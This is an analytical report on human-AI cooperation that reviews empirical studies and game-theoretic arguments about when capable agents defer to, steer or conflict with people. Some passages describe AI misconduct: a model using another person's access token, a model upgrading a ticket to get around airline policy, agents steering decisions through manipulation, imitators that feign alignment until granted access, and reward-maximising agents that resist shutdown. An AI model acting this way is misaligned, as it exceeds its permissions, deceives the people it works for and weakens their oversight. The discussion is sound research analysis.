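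An agent may be tempted to steer a person's decision in the same situations where it is tempted to override her. At 95% confidence, the agent in the off-switch calculation expects 9 from acting alone and 8.5 from presenting the matter honestly and letting her decide. If it can present the matter so that she is bound to agree, it expects 9 and keeps her goodwill, as long as she doesn't find out. The better it can predict her, the more easily it can steer her, and her approval then provides no check on its judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the reward depends on the person's real goal and not on her approval. That removes the motive to lie for a better rating, but an agent could still have a motive to lie for her own good.

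### Respect for the person's say, or fixed rules

On one view, aligned intent is enough for all of this. People want a say in their own affairs, so an agent trying to do what they want will give them one. The off-switch calculation can include this preference. If making the decision herself is worth *v* to the person, acting alone yields 20*p* − 10 − *v*, and the agent defers as long as *p* ≤ 1 − *e* + *v*/10. With an error rate of 10%, a *v* of 1 is enough to make the agent defer even when it is certain (*p* = 1).

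But when an agent weighs one value against others, the others can outweigh it. If the action is worth ±1,000 and *v* is still 1, the threshold drops back to 90.1%. A person might care more about having a say when more is at stake, but the agent has to estimate how much more, and its estimate may be wrong in the same way as the rest of its model. This is the main reason for wanting fixed rules, which apply whatever the agent calculates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar case against relying on expected value alone. In its example, an agent gets no reward after shutting down but still gets a little in states that people would call catastrophic, so if it only maximises expected reward, it has no reason to shut down in those states.

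Fixed rules need exceptions. Under a common version of the shutdown rule, an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the rule depend on the circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage them. Someone still has to judge which circumstances apply, and if the agent does, the rule again depends on its judgement.

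Anthropic has reported examples of both difficulties. In one, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the model lacked the login it needed for a user's task on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It looked for one, found an access token that it recognised as someone else's, and used it without asking. In the other, a test described in the announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the model acted for an airline whose rules forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. It upgraded the customer's ticket to a class that allowed changes, then changed the flight.

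Neither report establishes what the agent was trying to do. The model that took the token may have been trying to help and wrongly assumed that nobody would mind. But training that rewarded finished tasks may equally have taught it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, and then this would not be a mistake by an agent that means well.

A rule against using credentials that the user hasn't supplied would have stopped the model from taking the token, and the model wouldn't have needed to estimate what anyone wanted. Rules were not enough in the airline test, where the model followed the wording of the airline's policy but defeated its purpose. More rules would have helped only if someone had anticipated the upgrade. Asking the airline whether it allowed such changes would have resolved the question, but the model would first have had to recognise that it needed to ask.

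## The human's part: understanding, reliance and trust

An agent can ask or warn at the right moment and still fail, because the person has to act on the message. Suppose the archaeology agent notices that the researcher has misread the date column and tells her so, pointing to two rows that prove it. She is in a hurry and has had three false alarms that week, so she ignores the warning. If the agent had no way of knowing how she would react, it took the best action given its beliefs, but the analysis is still wrong. Sufficiency, the premise that an agent cooperates successfully by taking the best action given its beliefs, depends on how often this happens. Experiments with real users give some idea of how often it does.

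### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which puts tests with different units on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. For example, if people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means people with AI average about 65.

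AI augmented people's performance on average. People with AI beat people alone by *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, there was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

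*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone was −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall has therefore persisted with generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies, but the intervals for the two shortfalls overlap, so the figures don't show that it has grown. Part of it may come from the comparison itself. When the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever happened to do better in that experiment counts as the better one, which sets the standard slightly too high.

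The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. The last column of the table gives the calculated share of cases in which at least one of the two would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

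| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Someone who always knew whether to use their own answer or the AI's would reach the figure in the last column. People came close to it with the birds. With the hotel reviews, they would have scored 73% by accepting everything the AI suggested, but using their own judgement lowered their score by four points. Vaccaro et al. suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In over 95% of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If this arrangement continues as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people did worse than the AI alone.

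In the 2026 analysis, both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. It re-analysed an earlier meta-analysis and found positive synergy when people got both explanations and feedback on how their decisions turned out, but negative synergy when they got explanations alone. An archaeologist may find her agent's reason for excluding a grave convincing, but she learns how far to trust such reasons only by finding out later whether the exclusions were right.

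All these comparisons are between experiments that differ in other ways, so they can't establish causes. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments shrinks the 2026 shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains significant. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and people made only small checks. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

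### Medical advice that got lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, traced where people and LLMs failed to work together well. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

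When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who could search the web, chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Using the models therefore did not improve people's performance compared with the control group.

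The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second comes mostly from what the models were told. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors expect such omissions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions to find out. An AI with a good partner model would do the same, so this loss counts against the models' skill as partners more than against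 Sufficiency.

The second loss came after the model had suggested a relevant condition. The model did so in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one, so people must have left out the right suggestion about half the time or more. This was easy to do because most of the suggestions were wrong. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were right, which is hardly better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

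A more capable agent could have given one clear recommendation and checked that the person understood it. The models in the trial date from 2024, and Bean and his co-authors say it is unclear whether improvements since then will help real users or only widen the gap between what models can do alone and what they can do with people. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to read the advice carefully. Still, the trial shows that an AI partner can state the right answer without the person acting on it. Tests with simulated users would have missed much of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

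### Developers who misjudged their tools

People who knew exactly when an AI tool would help would rarely lose by having access to one, since they could ignore it the rest of the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied software developers who had this choice on some of their tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

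Becker and colleagues found that the developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed, so a one-hour task took about 71 minutes. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been very small. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. They didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, so the most likely explanation is that they used it on tasks where it slowed them down and didn't notice. People who don't notice this even afterwards can't easily correct how much they rely on the tool.

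The follow-up had a different result but is much harder to interpret. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a similar experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. Many developers declined to take part because they now disliked working without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

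METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The tools had improved and the developers had gained experience with them, and the study can't separate these effects. Neither experiment tested the AI alone, so both provide evidence about augmentation but not synergy.

### Being good at working with AI

The same tool helps some people more than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied what makes the difference, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. They used item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to score tests. In its simplest form, a person of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

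1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

A person's probability of answering a question correctly is one half when their ability, *θ*, equals the question's difficulty, and it rises with ability. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person a second ability, *κ*, for answering questions with an AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the version with both abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than *θ* alone, which suggests that working well with AI takes more than being clever and having a good tool.

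*Theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows, thinks or wants, predicted *κ*. People with more of it did better with the AI but no better alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that, within one person's session, the AI gave better responses when the person was taking more account of its perspective. This is a correlation, so something else about these people could explain part of it. But it makes sense, since someone who thinks about what information the AI lacks will tell it more. The participants in the medical trial who left out symptoms may not have considered this.

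GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone, so the gains count as augmentation in this report. Some of the results come closer to synergy. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, and those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the ones it could answer. If people had only been copying the AI's answers, they would have improved only on the questions it could answer.

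Riedl and Rosas infer that only the person adapted in these sessions. The gains seemed to come from a general skill that each person brought, with no sign of the question-by-question variation that Riedl and Rosas would expect if the AI had also been adapting. This evidence is indirect, but if the inference is right, the person was doing most of the partner modelling for both sides. An agent that did more of this modelling might be most helpful to people who do it badly, but those people might also be the hardest to model because they tell the agent the least.

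### Tools that wait to be asked

A defender of the argument can fairly object that most of these studies tested the wrong kind of system, because the argument is about a planner that treats the person as part of the world it plans in. The chatbots in the medical trial mostly answered what people typed, and the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly offered a suggestion and left the rest to the user. Some developers in METR's second study used agents such as Claude Code, which do plan their work, but the study measured how long tasks took, not whether the agents anticipated what the developer would misunderstand. A shortfall with such tools shows that good answers are not enough for good joint work, but it leaves open whether an agent that plans around the person's likely reactions would also fail.

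Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested agents closer to the kind the argument describes. In one of their examples, a person and an AI need both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire. They can see each other move but can't talk, and the hydrant is nearer to the person. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will take a longer route to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching and will adjust, the agent does better to head for the hydrant, because the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher.

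The agent therefore needs a model of what the person believes about its goal. Yu and colleagues assumed that people start with some probability *λ*(*g*) for each possible goal *g* and update it with each move they see:

belief in *g* ∝ *λ*(*g*) × π(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *g*) × π(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *g*) × …,

where π(*a* | *g*) is how likely the person thinks an agent with goal *g* is to make the move *a*. Suppose there are two goals, a star and a triangle, which the person thinks equally likely. A step that brings the agent closer to both leaves the belief at 50%. If the person expects a certain step 80% of the time from an agent going to the star and 20% of the time from one going to the triangle, seeing it raises the belief in the star to 80%, and a second such step raises it to 94%. A short detour that makes the goal obvious can be worth more than the shortest path.

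In an experiment with 300 online workers, people were poor at inferring an agent's goal unless it had been trained to make that goal clear. Participants watched the agent's first few moves and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. When the agent took the shortest path or imitated ordinary human play, they were right only about 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose when the researchers rewarded the agent in training for making its goal easy to infer. It rose most when the training used a realistic model of human movement, learned from recorded games, instead of assuming that people expect perfect play.

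In one experiment, 400 people each played 30 rounds with one of five agents. The person and the agent had to reach matching goals without colliding or communicating. The agent that took account of people's beliefs did significantly better than the other four, which included one that modelled only people's behaviour and two that had trained with varied partners, one of them by fictitious co-play. This supports the argument, made in defence of Sufficiency, that a good planner can make itself easy to follow.

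It supports Transfer less, because the agent got its theory of how people form beliefs from its designers instead of discovering it. The theory can also be wrong for a particular person. When a simulated partner inferred the agent's goal, the belief-modelling agent scored 0.77 and the behaviour-modelling agent scored 0.66. When the simulated partner ignored the agent, the belief-modelling agent did worse, scoring 0.58 against 0.63.

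### Whether the agent is on the person's side

In those experiments, the agent's "intention" was only the square it was heading for, and everyone knew that both players scored together. People who work with an AI system often don't know that it shares their aims. The agent's intentions are aligned by assumption here, but the person working with it can't see that they are. To her, an aligned agent may look just like one that only acts aligned while doing so serves some other purpose.

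Suppose the archaeologist is deciding whether to let her agent edit the only full copy of her excavation database. If it is aligned, this saves her 10 hours. If it is an imitator, she expects to lose the equivalent of 990 hours. Let *p* be the probability she gives to its being aligned. She gains on average only if

10*p* > 990(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.99.

At 98% she should refuse, and if the agent was aligned, she loses the 10 hours even though neither of them made a mistake. The agent may know exactly what she believes and why, and may have done everything it could, in which case better planning would not have changed the result.

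A good record doesn't necessarily help, because an aligned agent and an imitator waiting for access to the database would both do a month of careful work. If both were certain to behave well, she would learn nothing from the month and *p* would stay at 98%. Reassurance doesn't help either, because both would offer it. She needs evidence that an imitator would be less likely to produce. If an imitator had a 75% chance of giving itself away during the month, and nothing went wrong, *p* would rise to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25), or about 99.5%, and she should agree. Whether such evidence exists depends mostly on what people can inspect and test. An agent can submit to tests, but its wish to be transparent isn't enough to make it so.

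Caution also has drawbacks that compound. If she keeps back her reasons and her unpublished notes, the agent will understand her less well and make more mistakes, which will look like grounds for more caution. One participant in the medical trial apparently withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggested conditions against it. This was a sensible test of the model's competence, but it left the model with less information than the participant had. Others relied on the model too much, including one who explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

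In a 2019 study, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found evidence that people's beliefs about a partner can outweigh how it behaves. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Their partner was either another person or a computer program, and the researchers told them truthfully or falsely which it was. Programs that people believed were human were better than real people at getting them to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a program, and it didn't return as they experienced the program's cooperative play.

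The players had partly conflicting interests rather than shared aims, and attitudes may have changed now that many people use AI systems every day. Some players may also have felt that exploiting a machine hurts nobody, without suspecting the program of anything. But the result shows that identical behaviour can get less cooperation once people know a machine is behind it. Hiding that the agent is a machine would be a poor remedy, because deceiving a partner is itself a failure of cooperation and would give her good reason to trust the agent less if she found out.

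Often a better remedy is to make trust less necessary. If the archaeologist first makes a backup that the agent can't reach, and restoring it would take 30 hours, she should allow the edits whenever *p* exceeds 30/40, or 75%, so at 98% she can allow them without hesitation. The agent can suggest the backup itself. An imitator might suggest it too, but the backup protects her either way, as long as she can check that it works. A good planner that understood her worry would probably think of it, which partly restores the case for Sufficiency.

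Backups can restore lost data, but they can't make a leaked secret private again. If she tells the agent where an unexcavated cemetery is, looters might learn the location, so she may reasonably withhold it even from an agent that would never have passed it on.

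## People who adapt to the agent and people with other aims

An archaeologist who works with an agent every day will change her habits. She may check its work less, or forget how to do what it now does for her. Other people, such as those at laboratories that compete with hers for equipment, will also respond to the agent. Part of the case for Transfer was that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes about a partner, but that limit assumes the partner's way of behaving stays fixed. Shared aim covers only the agent's principal, so it doesn't apply to the other laboratories.

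### A world that responds

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that most AI research leaves such responses out. They call this approach solipsistic, after the philosophical view that only one's own mind exists, and find three assumptions in it:

- *Exogeneity*: what the agent learns to do has no effect on the process that generates its data.
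- *Stationarity*: the situations it meets after release resemble those in training and testing.
- *Singleton framing*: the agent is a lone optimiser acting on the world, and other people are things to predict, not actors who respond to it strategically.

A fixed benchmark satisfies all three, because its questions stay the same however the agent answers them. People, organisations and other AI systems change what they do. The resulting loss is the *train-test-deploy gap*,

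*J*<sub>train</sub>(*π*) − *J*<sub>deploy</sub>(*π*),

where *π* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, *J*<sub>train</sub> is its average score in the world as it was before release, and *J*<sub>deploy</sub> is its average score once others have responded. In one imagined case, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. Each system did well by its own measure.

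Some training methods already depart from these assumptions. Assistance games treat the person as a second player, and CollabLLM rewarded replies based on how a simulated user responded, though only within one conversation. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge research on strategic interaction but say it still plays only a minor role in how developers build leading models.

The paper's main claim is that cooperation is not a capability developers can scale up. Trivedi et al. define it as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Choosing among equilibria can be hard even for two agents with identical aims. On this definition, cooperation cannot be a single agent's skill, just as no single driver can decide which side of the road a country drives on. The claim is therefore partly true by definition. The argument from planning skill needs only that a skilled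 planner would play its own part in the process well, and the claim leaves that open.

### How an improvement can backfire

Trivedi and colleagues call an agent's optimisation *self-undermining* when a change that raises its score in training lowers its score after release. They prove that this happens under four conditions, provided that others respond strongly enough:

1. Others respond to the agent in whatever way is best for them.
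2. Their responses change smoothly as the agent changes, without sudden jumps.
3. The change would help the agent if everyone else carried on as before.
4. Others' responses harm the agent.

If *θ* is an adjustable setting of the agent, *J* its score after release and *π*<sub>*j*</sub> the behaviour of another actor *j*, the effect of a small change is

d*J*/d*θ* = ∂*J*/∂*θ* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (∂*J*/∂*π*<sub>*j*</sub>) × (d*π*<sub>*j*</sub>/d*θ*).

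The first term is the gain if nobody else reacts, and it is positive by the third condition. The sum is the effect of everyone's reactions, and it is negative by the fourth condition. The second condition ensures that these rates of change exist.

Suppose the archaeologist's agent books time on a dating machine that several laboratories share. According to last year's records, each extra provisional booking gains her 3 hours. But when the queue grows, the other laboratories make *r* extra bookings for each of hers, and each of those reduces her time by 2 hours. An extra booking then gains her 3 − 2*r* hours. She gains an hour if *r* is 1 but loses an hour if *r* is 2, though a test on last year's records would still show a gain of 3 hours.

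The proof is short because the conditions already assume most of the result, so it only has to add a positive number to a larger negative one. One condition is that others' responses do harm, and whether the result applies to a real case depends mainly on whether they do. They do in the booking example because the laboratories all want the same hours.

### When the partner wants the same thing

Now suppose that the archaeologist and her agent share one score, *J*, and that she responds to a change in the agent in the best way. Call the old and new agent *θ* and *θ*′, and her old and new behaviour *b* and *b*′. Then

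*J*(*θ*′, *b*′) ≥ *J*(*θ*′, *b*) > *J*(*θ*, *b*).

The first inequality holds because she could have kept her old behaviour, so she changed it only if the new behaviour was at least as good. The second inequality is the third condition, that the change to the agent helps if she carries on as before. So the change still helps after she adapts, and the fourth condition fails. For example, if the agent gets better at cleaning data, she can stop cleaning it herself and spend the time on the graves. In the Overcooked experiments, people who learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way similarly helped the team.

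The proposition therefore applies mainly where aims differ. It can also apply where aims are shared but people adapt badly, and Trivedi and colleagues' mathematics allows for this. To justify the second condition, they mention models like the one in *The Off-Switch Game*, where people slip less often when more is at stake. Suppose a slip causes a loss of *d* and happens with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*d*</sup>). When *d* is 4, the archaeologist slips 1.8% of the time and loses 0.07 on average. An agent that repairs half the damage reduces *d* to 2. This would halve her average loss if she stayed as careful as before, but she now slips 12% of the time and loses 0.24 on average.

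Being less careful also saves her effort, which this score leaves out. If she values the effort saved at more than the extra 0.17, the agent has made her better off overall.

### Skills that people stop practising

Lost skill is the more serious case, because people can respond sensibly to the agent each day and still do harm over years. Trivedi et al. imagine AI becoming standard in radiology. Junior doctors learn from scans that the AI has already marked, while senior doctors get less practice reading scans unaided. Both groups catch fewer of the AI's errors, and the AI then learns from their approvals.

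Suppose the archaeologist's agent gets 10% of database entries wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of entries wrong. A new version gets only 5% wrong. If it is tested while she still catches 80% of the errors, the expected result is that 1% of entries will stay wrong. But after a year of finding little to correct, she catches only 40% of the errors, and 3% of entries stay wrong. The new version leaves fewer entries wrong than the old one did only if she catches more than 60% of its errors.

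The evidence that Trivedi and colleagues cite comes from simpler tools, none of which was designed to keep its users in practice. Habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way, and writers with a spell-checker paid less attention to spelling. Other examples are less direct. Predictive text made people's writing less varied, which is a change of habit but not necessarily a lost ability. The study of machine translation found that students readily adopted it. There is a concern that they learn less as a result, but the study did not show this.

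An agent that plans well and aims to serve the archaeologist's interests could try to preserve her skill at classifying entries. It could leave a tenth of them for her to classify before showing its own answer, and tell her if her accuracy falls. Whether it should do this depends on what she still needs the skill for. Someone who always has satellite navigation may reasonably give up reading maps, but the archaeologist needs her skill to catch the agent's errors and defend her results.

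Loss of skill therefore doesn't refute the argument if the agent can predict effects over years and knows how skills decline. Models whose training rewarded only a few turns of conversation may lack this foresight. Ordinary tests of joint skill also wouldn't detect this loss, because they measure a team only once. Trivedi et al. recommend testing the same people over many sessions, with intervals between them.

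### Whether responses are just harder to predict

A defender of Transfer could answer that if people respond to the agent, the agent should predict their responses too. Trivedi and colleagues offer two replies and hold that either alone would defeat this objection.

One reply is that any predictor's knowledge has limits. Releasing a powerful system creates situations that have never existed, so no data describe them. People may also react to the predictions, which Trivedi et al. call *reflexivity*. And the number of possible combinations of responses grows too fast for anyone to model them all.

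A prediction can still be accurate when people react to it. Suppose an agent publishes a forecast *f* of how many people will use the laboratory on Monday, and the forecast puts some of them off, so that 90 − *f*/2 turn up. If it forecasts 80, only 50 people come, but if it forecasts 60, exactly 60 come. An agent that knows how people react can find the forecast that comes true, but there is no such forecast for someone who deliberately does the opposite of whatever it predicts. A rival may have reason to do that, but the archaeologist usually benefits when her agent anticipates her.

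Trivedi and colleagues' main example is the financial markets, where rival traders exploit any predictable pattern until it disappears. They also cite epidemics, where people change their behaviour after hearing a forecast. People's aims overlap more in an epidemic than in a market, so rivalry can't be the only source of the difficulty.

The other two limits matter more when more people are involved. An agent working with one researcher can try a new way of working for a week and see how she responds. A whole profession's response is harder to test in advance and may be hard to reverse. But people manage to cooperate without fully predicting one another, by acting in small steps, asking questions and changing their plans. The limits of knowledge are a good objection to an agent that works everything out beforehand, but a competent planner would expect to be wrong and leave room for corrections.

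Trivedi and colleagues add that if greater scale were enough, failures between interacting systems should shrink as capability grows. They cite language models that retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games and fail to coordinate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* explains why such games are weak evidence about advanced agents. Models' choices depend heavily on how the experimenter words the game, the models have probably read about the classic games in training, and they don't pursue goals consistently. The same doubts apply when models cooperate. In *RealCLI*, a more realistic test, agents that did better alone also tended to finish more tasks with a user.

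### Why predicting consent is not enough

Trivedi and colleagues' second reply is that even a perfect predictor would have no right to impose the result it had calculated. People in open societies can challenge decisions that affect them, contribute what they know and demand reasons. They also disagree about values, and pursuing any single objective favours some people's values over others'. If people come to see an arrangement as illegitimate, they resist it or withdraw, and it stops working.

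This reply is persuasive about public decisions. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a village would agree to an excavation of its old burial ground after a year of meetings. The agent still can't start digging as if the villagers had agreed, because their consent would have come from discussing the plan, and no discussion has taken place. But a good predictor would also know that the villagers would object to being bypassed, so it would advise the archaeologist to hold the meetings. The reply shows that prediction can't replace taking part, but it gives no reason to think that an agent that predicts well would take part badly.

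When an agent works with only one researcher, legitimacy adds little to her own wish for a say in decisions, which an intent-aligned agent already takes into account. But what people want changes as they use a system. If the archaeologist comes to ask only the questions her agent answers well, the agent will be doing what she wants, but her satisfaction will no longer be good evidence that it is serving her original aims.

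### Training, competition and rules

Trivedi et al. also consider whether developers can simply train models to be cooperative, for instance to defer and ask questions. They reply that models learn such behaviour from a fixed set of human judgements, while people's preferences change after release, and that a capable model may learn to look cooperative during tests while pursuing something else. The second problem concerns bad intentions. The first is a reason to train and test agents with partners who adapt, which is close to what Trivedi et al. recommend. If such training makes agents better at cooperating, then cooperation is partly a skill.

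Another objection is that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. Trivedi and colleagues answer that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between partners who can recognise each other. Agents that meet once and anonymously don't satisfy these conditions. An assistant that someone uses every day and can replace comes much closer to satisfying them, so the objection is somewhat plausible in that case.

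Trivedi et al. argue that requiring agents to obey existing laws and professional norms may not be enough, because a capable system can search the rules for gaps faster than regulators can close them. Claude Opus 4.5 found such a gap when it upgraded a customer's ticket so that it could then change the flight. An agent can exploit a gap out of loyalty to its principal, at someone else's expense.

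### Agents with different principals

If every museum and laboratory has an agent that faithfully serves it, the agents will have different aims. Even very capable agents might then have conflicts that leave all of them worse off. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every party. For agents that maximise expected value, he traces costly conflict to three main causes: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination.

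Private information can cause conflict. Suppose two museums claim a collection worth 100 to each, and going to court would cost each of them 20. The first museum's agent knows whether its evidence is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. The second museum's agent thinks strong and weak evidence are equally likely. It could offer 61 to settle, which the first museum would accept either way, since even with strong evidence it expects only 60 from court. That would leave the second museum 39. If it offers 1 instead, the first museum accepts if its evidence is weak, because it then expects nothing from court, and the second museum keeps 99. If the evidence is strong, the first museum refuses, and the second museum expects 20 − 20 = 0 from court. The low offer is better for the second museum because it yields 49.5 on average, but half the time it leads to a court case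 that costs the two museums a total of 40.

Both museums would prefer a settlement if the first could prove that its evidence was strong. But the first museum might withhold the proof because the document containing it also weakens the museum's claim to other objects. AGIs might handle this problem better than people do. Clifton suggests that they could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have the copies report only what the agents need to reach a bargain.

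More capable agents could also make binding promises. If the museums dispute a single mask, they might toss a coin, but the loser would have no reason to give up the mask unless something bound it to the result. Clifton suggests that AGIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. Museums can already use contracts and courts to enforce agreements, so the problem matters most where no outside authority can do this.

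These solutions may not be available when they are needed. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design successors, and an agent that stops to make itself more transparent could fall behind a rival. Some agents may also be too complex for anyone to verify what they disclose. Verification is harder still when the other party is a person. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such failures are especially likely between AI and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems hard to interpret. (A person has a similar problem in deciding whether to trust her own agent.)

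### Demands that clash

Miscoordination can survive any amount of skill at disclosure and commitment. Suppose each museum's agent must decide, before it knows what the other has done, whether to commit itself to a demand for 60% of the collection or stay flexible. These are the shares they get:

| | Second agent firm | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
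| **First agent flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will be firm, being firm is worth 54 on average and being flexible is worth 49. Two agents that both think this will both be firm and get nothing, even though each is doing its best for its museum. Asking the museums' directors first would not help, since they know no more about the other side's demands than their agents do. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) treats such cases, in which consulting the principals doesn't help, as one reason intent alignment may not prevent conflicts that the principals don't want.

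Being able to commit more firmly can make this problem worse, because it makes backing down harder. It can also help if an agent attaches a condition to its commitment in advance, such as going to an arbitrator if the two demands clash. That works only if both sides have prepared for it.

A similar problem remains when principals agree on what is fair. In another of Clifton's posts, which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, two principals agree on a fair way to weigh their interests and allow their agents to punish departures from it. The agents can still do very badly if they follow different equilibria or start from different beliefs. Shah commented that the best action depends strongly on one's partner, and that a mistake about the partner can have arbitrarily bad results.

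### One behaviour with two explanations

Watching the other party for a long time may not correct such a mistake. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* illustrates this with the ultimatum game. A Proposer offers a Responder a split of $10, and if the Responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the Alignment Newsletter's version, an agent watches a Responder play many rounds and learns that it rejects any offer under $4. The Responder may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair offers whatever the circumstances. Both explanations fit the observations perfectly, however many rounds the agent sees.

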